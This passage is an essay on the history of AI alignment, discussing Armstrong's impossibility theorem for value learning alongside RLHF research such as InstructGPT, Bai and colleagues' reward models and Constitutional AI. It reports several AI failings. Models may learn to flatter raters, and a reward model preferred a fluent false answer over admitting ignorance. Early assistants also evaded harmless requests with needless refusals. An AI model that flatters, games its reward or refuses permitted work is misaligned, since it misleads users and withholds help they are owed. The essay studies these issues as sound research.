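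Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that earlier alignment research had been rather abstract, and that they preferred to improve existing systems because this gave them a clear "feedback loop" about what worked. One of their examples of abstract research was a 2015 paper on *corrigibility*, which means a machine letting people correct it or switch it off. Armstrong co-wrote that paper, and it is the only work of his that they cite. They admitted that their own approach did not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems.

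Some of these measurements depend on the kind of judgement the theorem calls into question. If raters like flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will score better with similar raters. But other measurements do not depend on raters' tastes, such as how often a model invents facts when summarising or answering questions about a given text. InstructGPT did this less often than GPT-3.

Bai and colleagues also tested their reward model on comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written to represent helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It agreed with the researchers 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people in another company's test. Its most confident errors all concerned honesty. In the worst case, the question was how American presidential elections work, and the reward model strongly preferred a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors to a reply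 that admitted not knowing. Bai and colleagues knew that crowd workers did little fact-checking and often chose replies with web links that did not work. They expected that other methods might be better than human feedback at making models honest.

They therefore recognised that raters made systematic mistakes, so they looked for better ways to train honesty. Nobody disputed that a false answer about the number of electors was worse than a true one.

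When people disagree about what counts as a fault, repairing it takes more judgement. Anthropic's early assistants avoided harm by being evasive, often replying that they could not answer. *Constitutional AI* traced this partly to the instructions given to crowd workers, who had been asked which of two replies was more harmful or more harmless, and a refusal is usually harmless. For new tests, researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were about equally harmless. The measured gap in harmlessness between a model trained only to be helpful and one also trained to be harmless then became much smaller. The researchers believed the new instructions were responsible, though they had also changed which workers they used.

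This was probably an improvement, and it required only a sentence of instructions. But Anthropic's researchers decided for themselves that evasiveness was a mistake, which the workers' choices had not shown.

### Armstrong's case that the result matters

Armstrong thought the theorem mattered for exactly this kind of repair. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, he worked through the clickbait filter example. Programmers choose some examples, study how people engage with them and train a network to find similar posts. They label the posts it finds, retrain it several times, audit the results and look inside the network to remove obvious errors.

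He agreed that this could work. But clickbait is roughly something people are likely to click on and would not ultimately want to see. The clicks are behaviour, and the rest of the definition is about preferences. So the programmers rely on their own normative assumptions when they choose the first examples, label the later ones, decide what counts as an error and decide when to stop.

Armstrong contrasted this with training a network to recognise dogs, the sort of task on which Leike and colleagues had based their optimism. Programmers who label dogs are approximating a fairly objective category, whereas those who label clickbait are drawing on a set of evolved human habits that may have no neat definition. He therefore expected the clickbait filter to go wrong in new situations, where programmers would have to patch it with more assumptions. He also advised programmers to watch for cases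 where their assumptions differ from their users'.

Such differences are easy to find in RLHF. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must come from pairs of replies that were almost equally good, and they suspected that the sample was poor. Even so, the choice of which group's judgements to train the model on would matter a good deal.

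Armstrong advised programmers to be aware of their own assumptions, not to stop using them. He wrote that using them may be the only option until somebody solves the general problem. This may be another reason the theorem changed so little, since a developer who followed his advice would still collect labels, train a network and fix its faults.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much work the theorem leaves to be done. One compared the programmers to a jury, which courts use because written law only approximates what people think is right. Another argued that assuming simple values and fairly competent behaviour would at least rule out meaningless answers. This reader accepted that the inferred values would still be wrong, and that a machine might use them to keep drugged brains in vats, but thought researchers could then refine their model of human error. Armstrong doubted that such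 crude assumptions would rule out even the meaningless answers. He said he might agree if the reader meant a proper account of human biases, including how to tell anchoring from taste, but that this would assume the hard part was already done.

The reader's proposal resembles what developers did. They began with a crude model of raters, got something useful and corrected it as they went. Their models turned out far better than the reader's drugged brains. But the developers had also supplied instructions, written examples and a network trained on human text, so their success does not show that the crude assumptions were enough on their own.

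### Standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues questioned whether developers should try to infer preferences at all. They argued that preferences represent human values poorly, because people often choose for reasons that a ranking of outcomes leaves out, and some of their values may not be comparable on a single scale. They proposed aligning a system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having the people it affects agree on those standards.

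When a student asks whether her paper is ready, most people would agree that a tutor should tell her what is wrong with it. Adopting that standard is appealing because a developer would not have to work out whether the student secretly values flattery.

On this view, the theorem is correct, but developers do not need to ask the question it answers. People would still have to agree on the standards, and someone would have to recognise when a model had met them. For example, a tutor should be both candid and encouraging, and flattery may again sway the raters who judge the balance.

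Companies had started writing down standards before this critique appeared. *Constitutional AI* justified written principles as a way to make human supervision more efficient, more transparent and better targeted.
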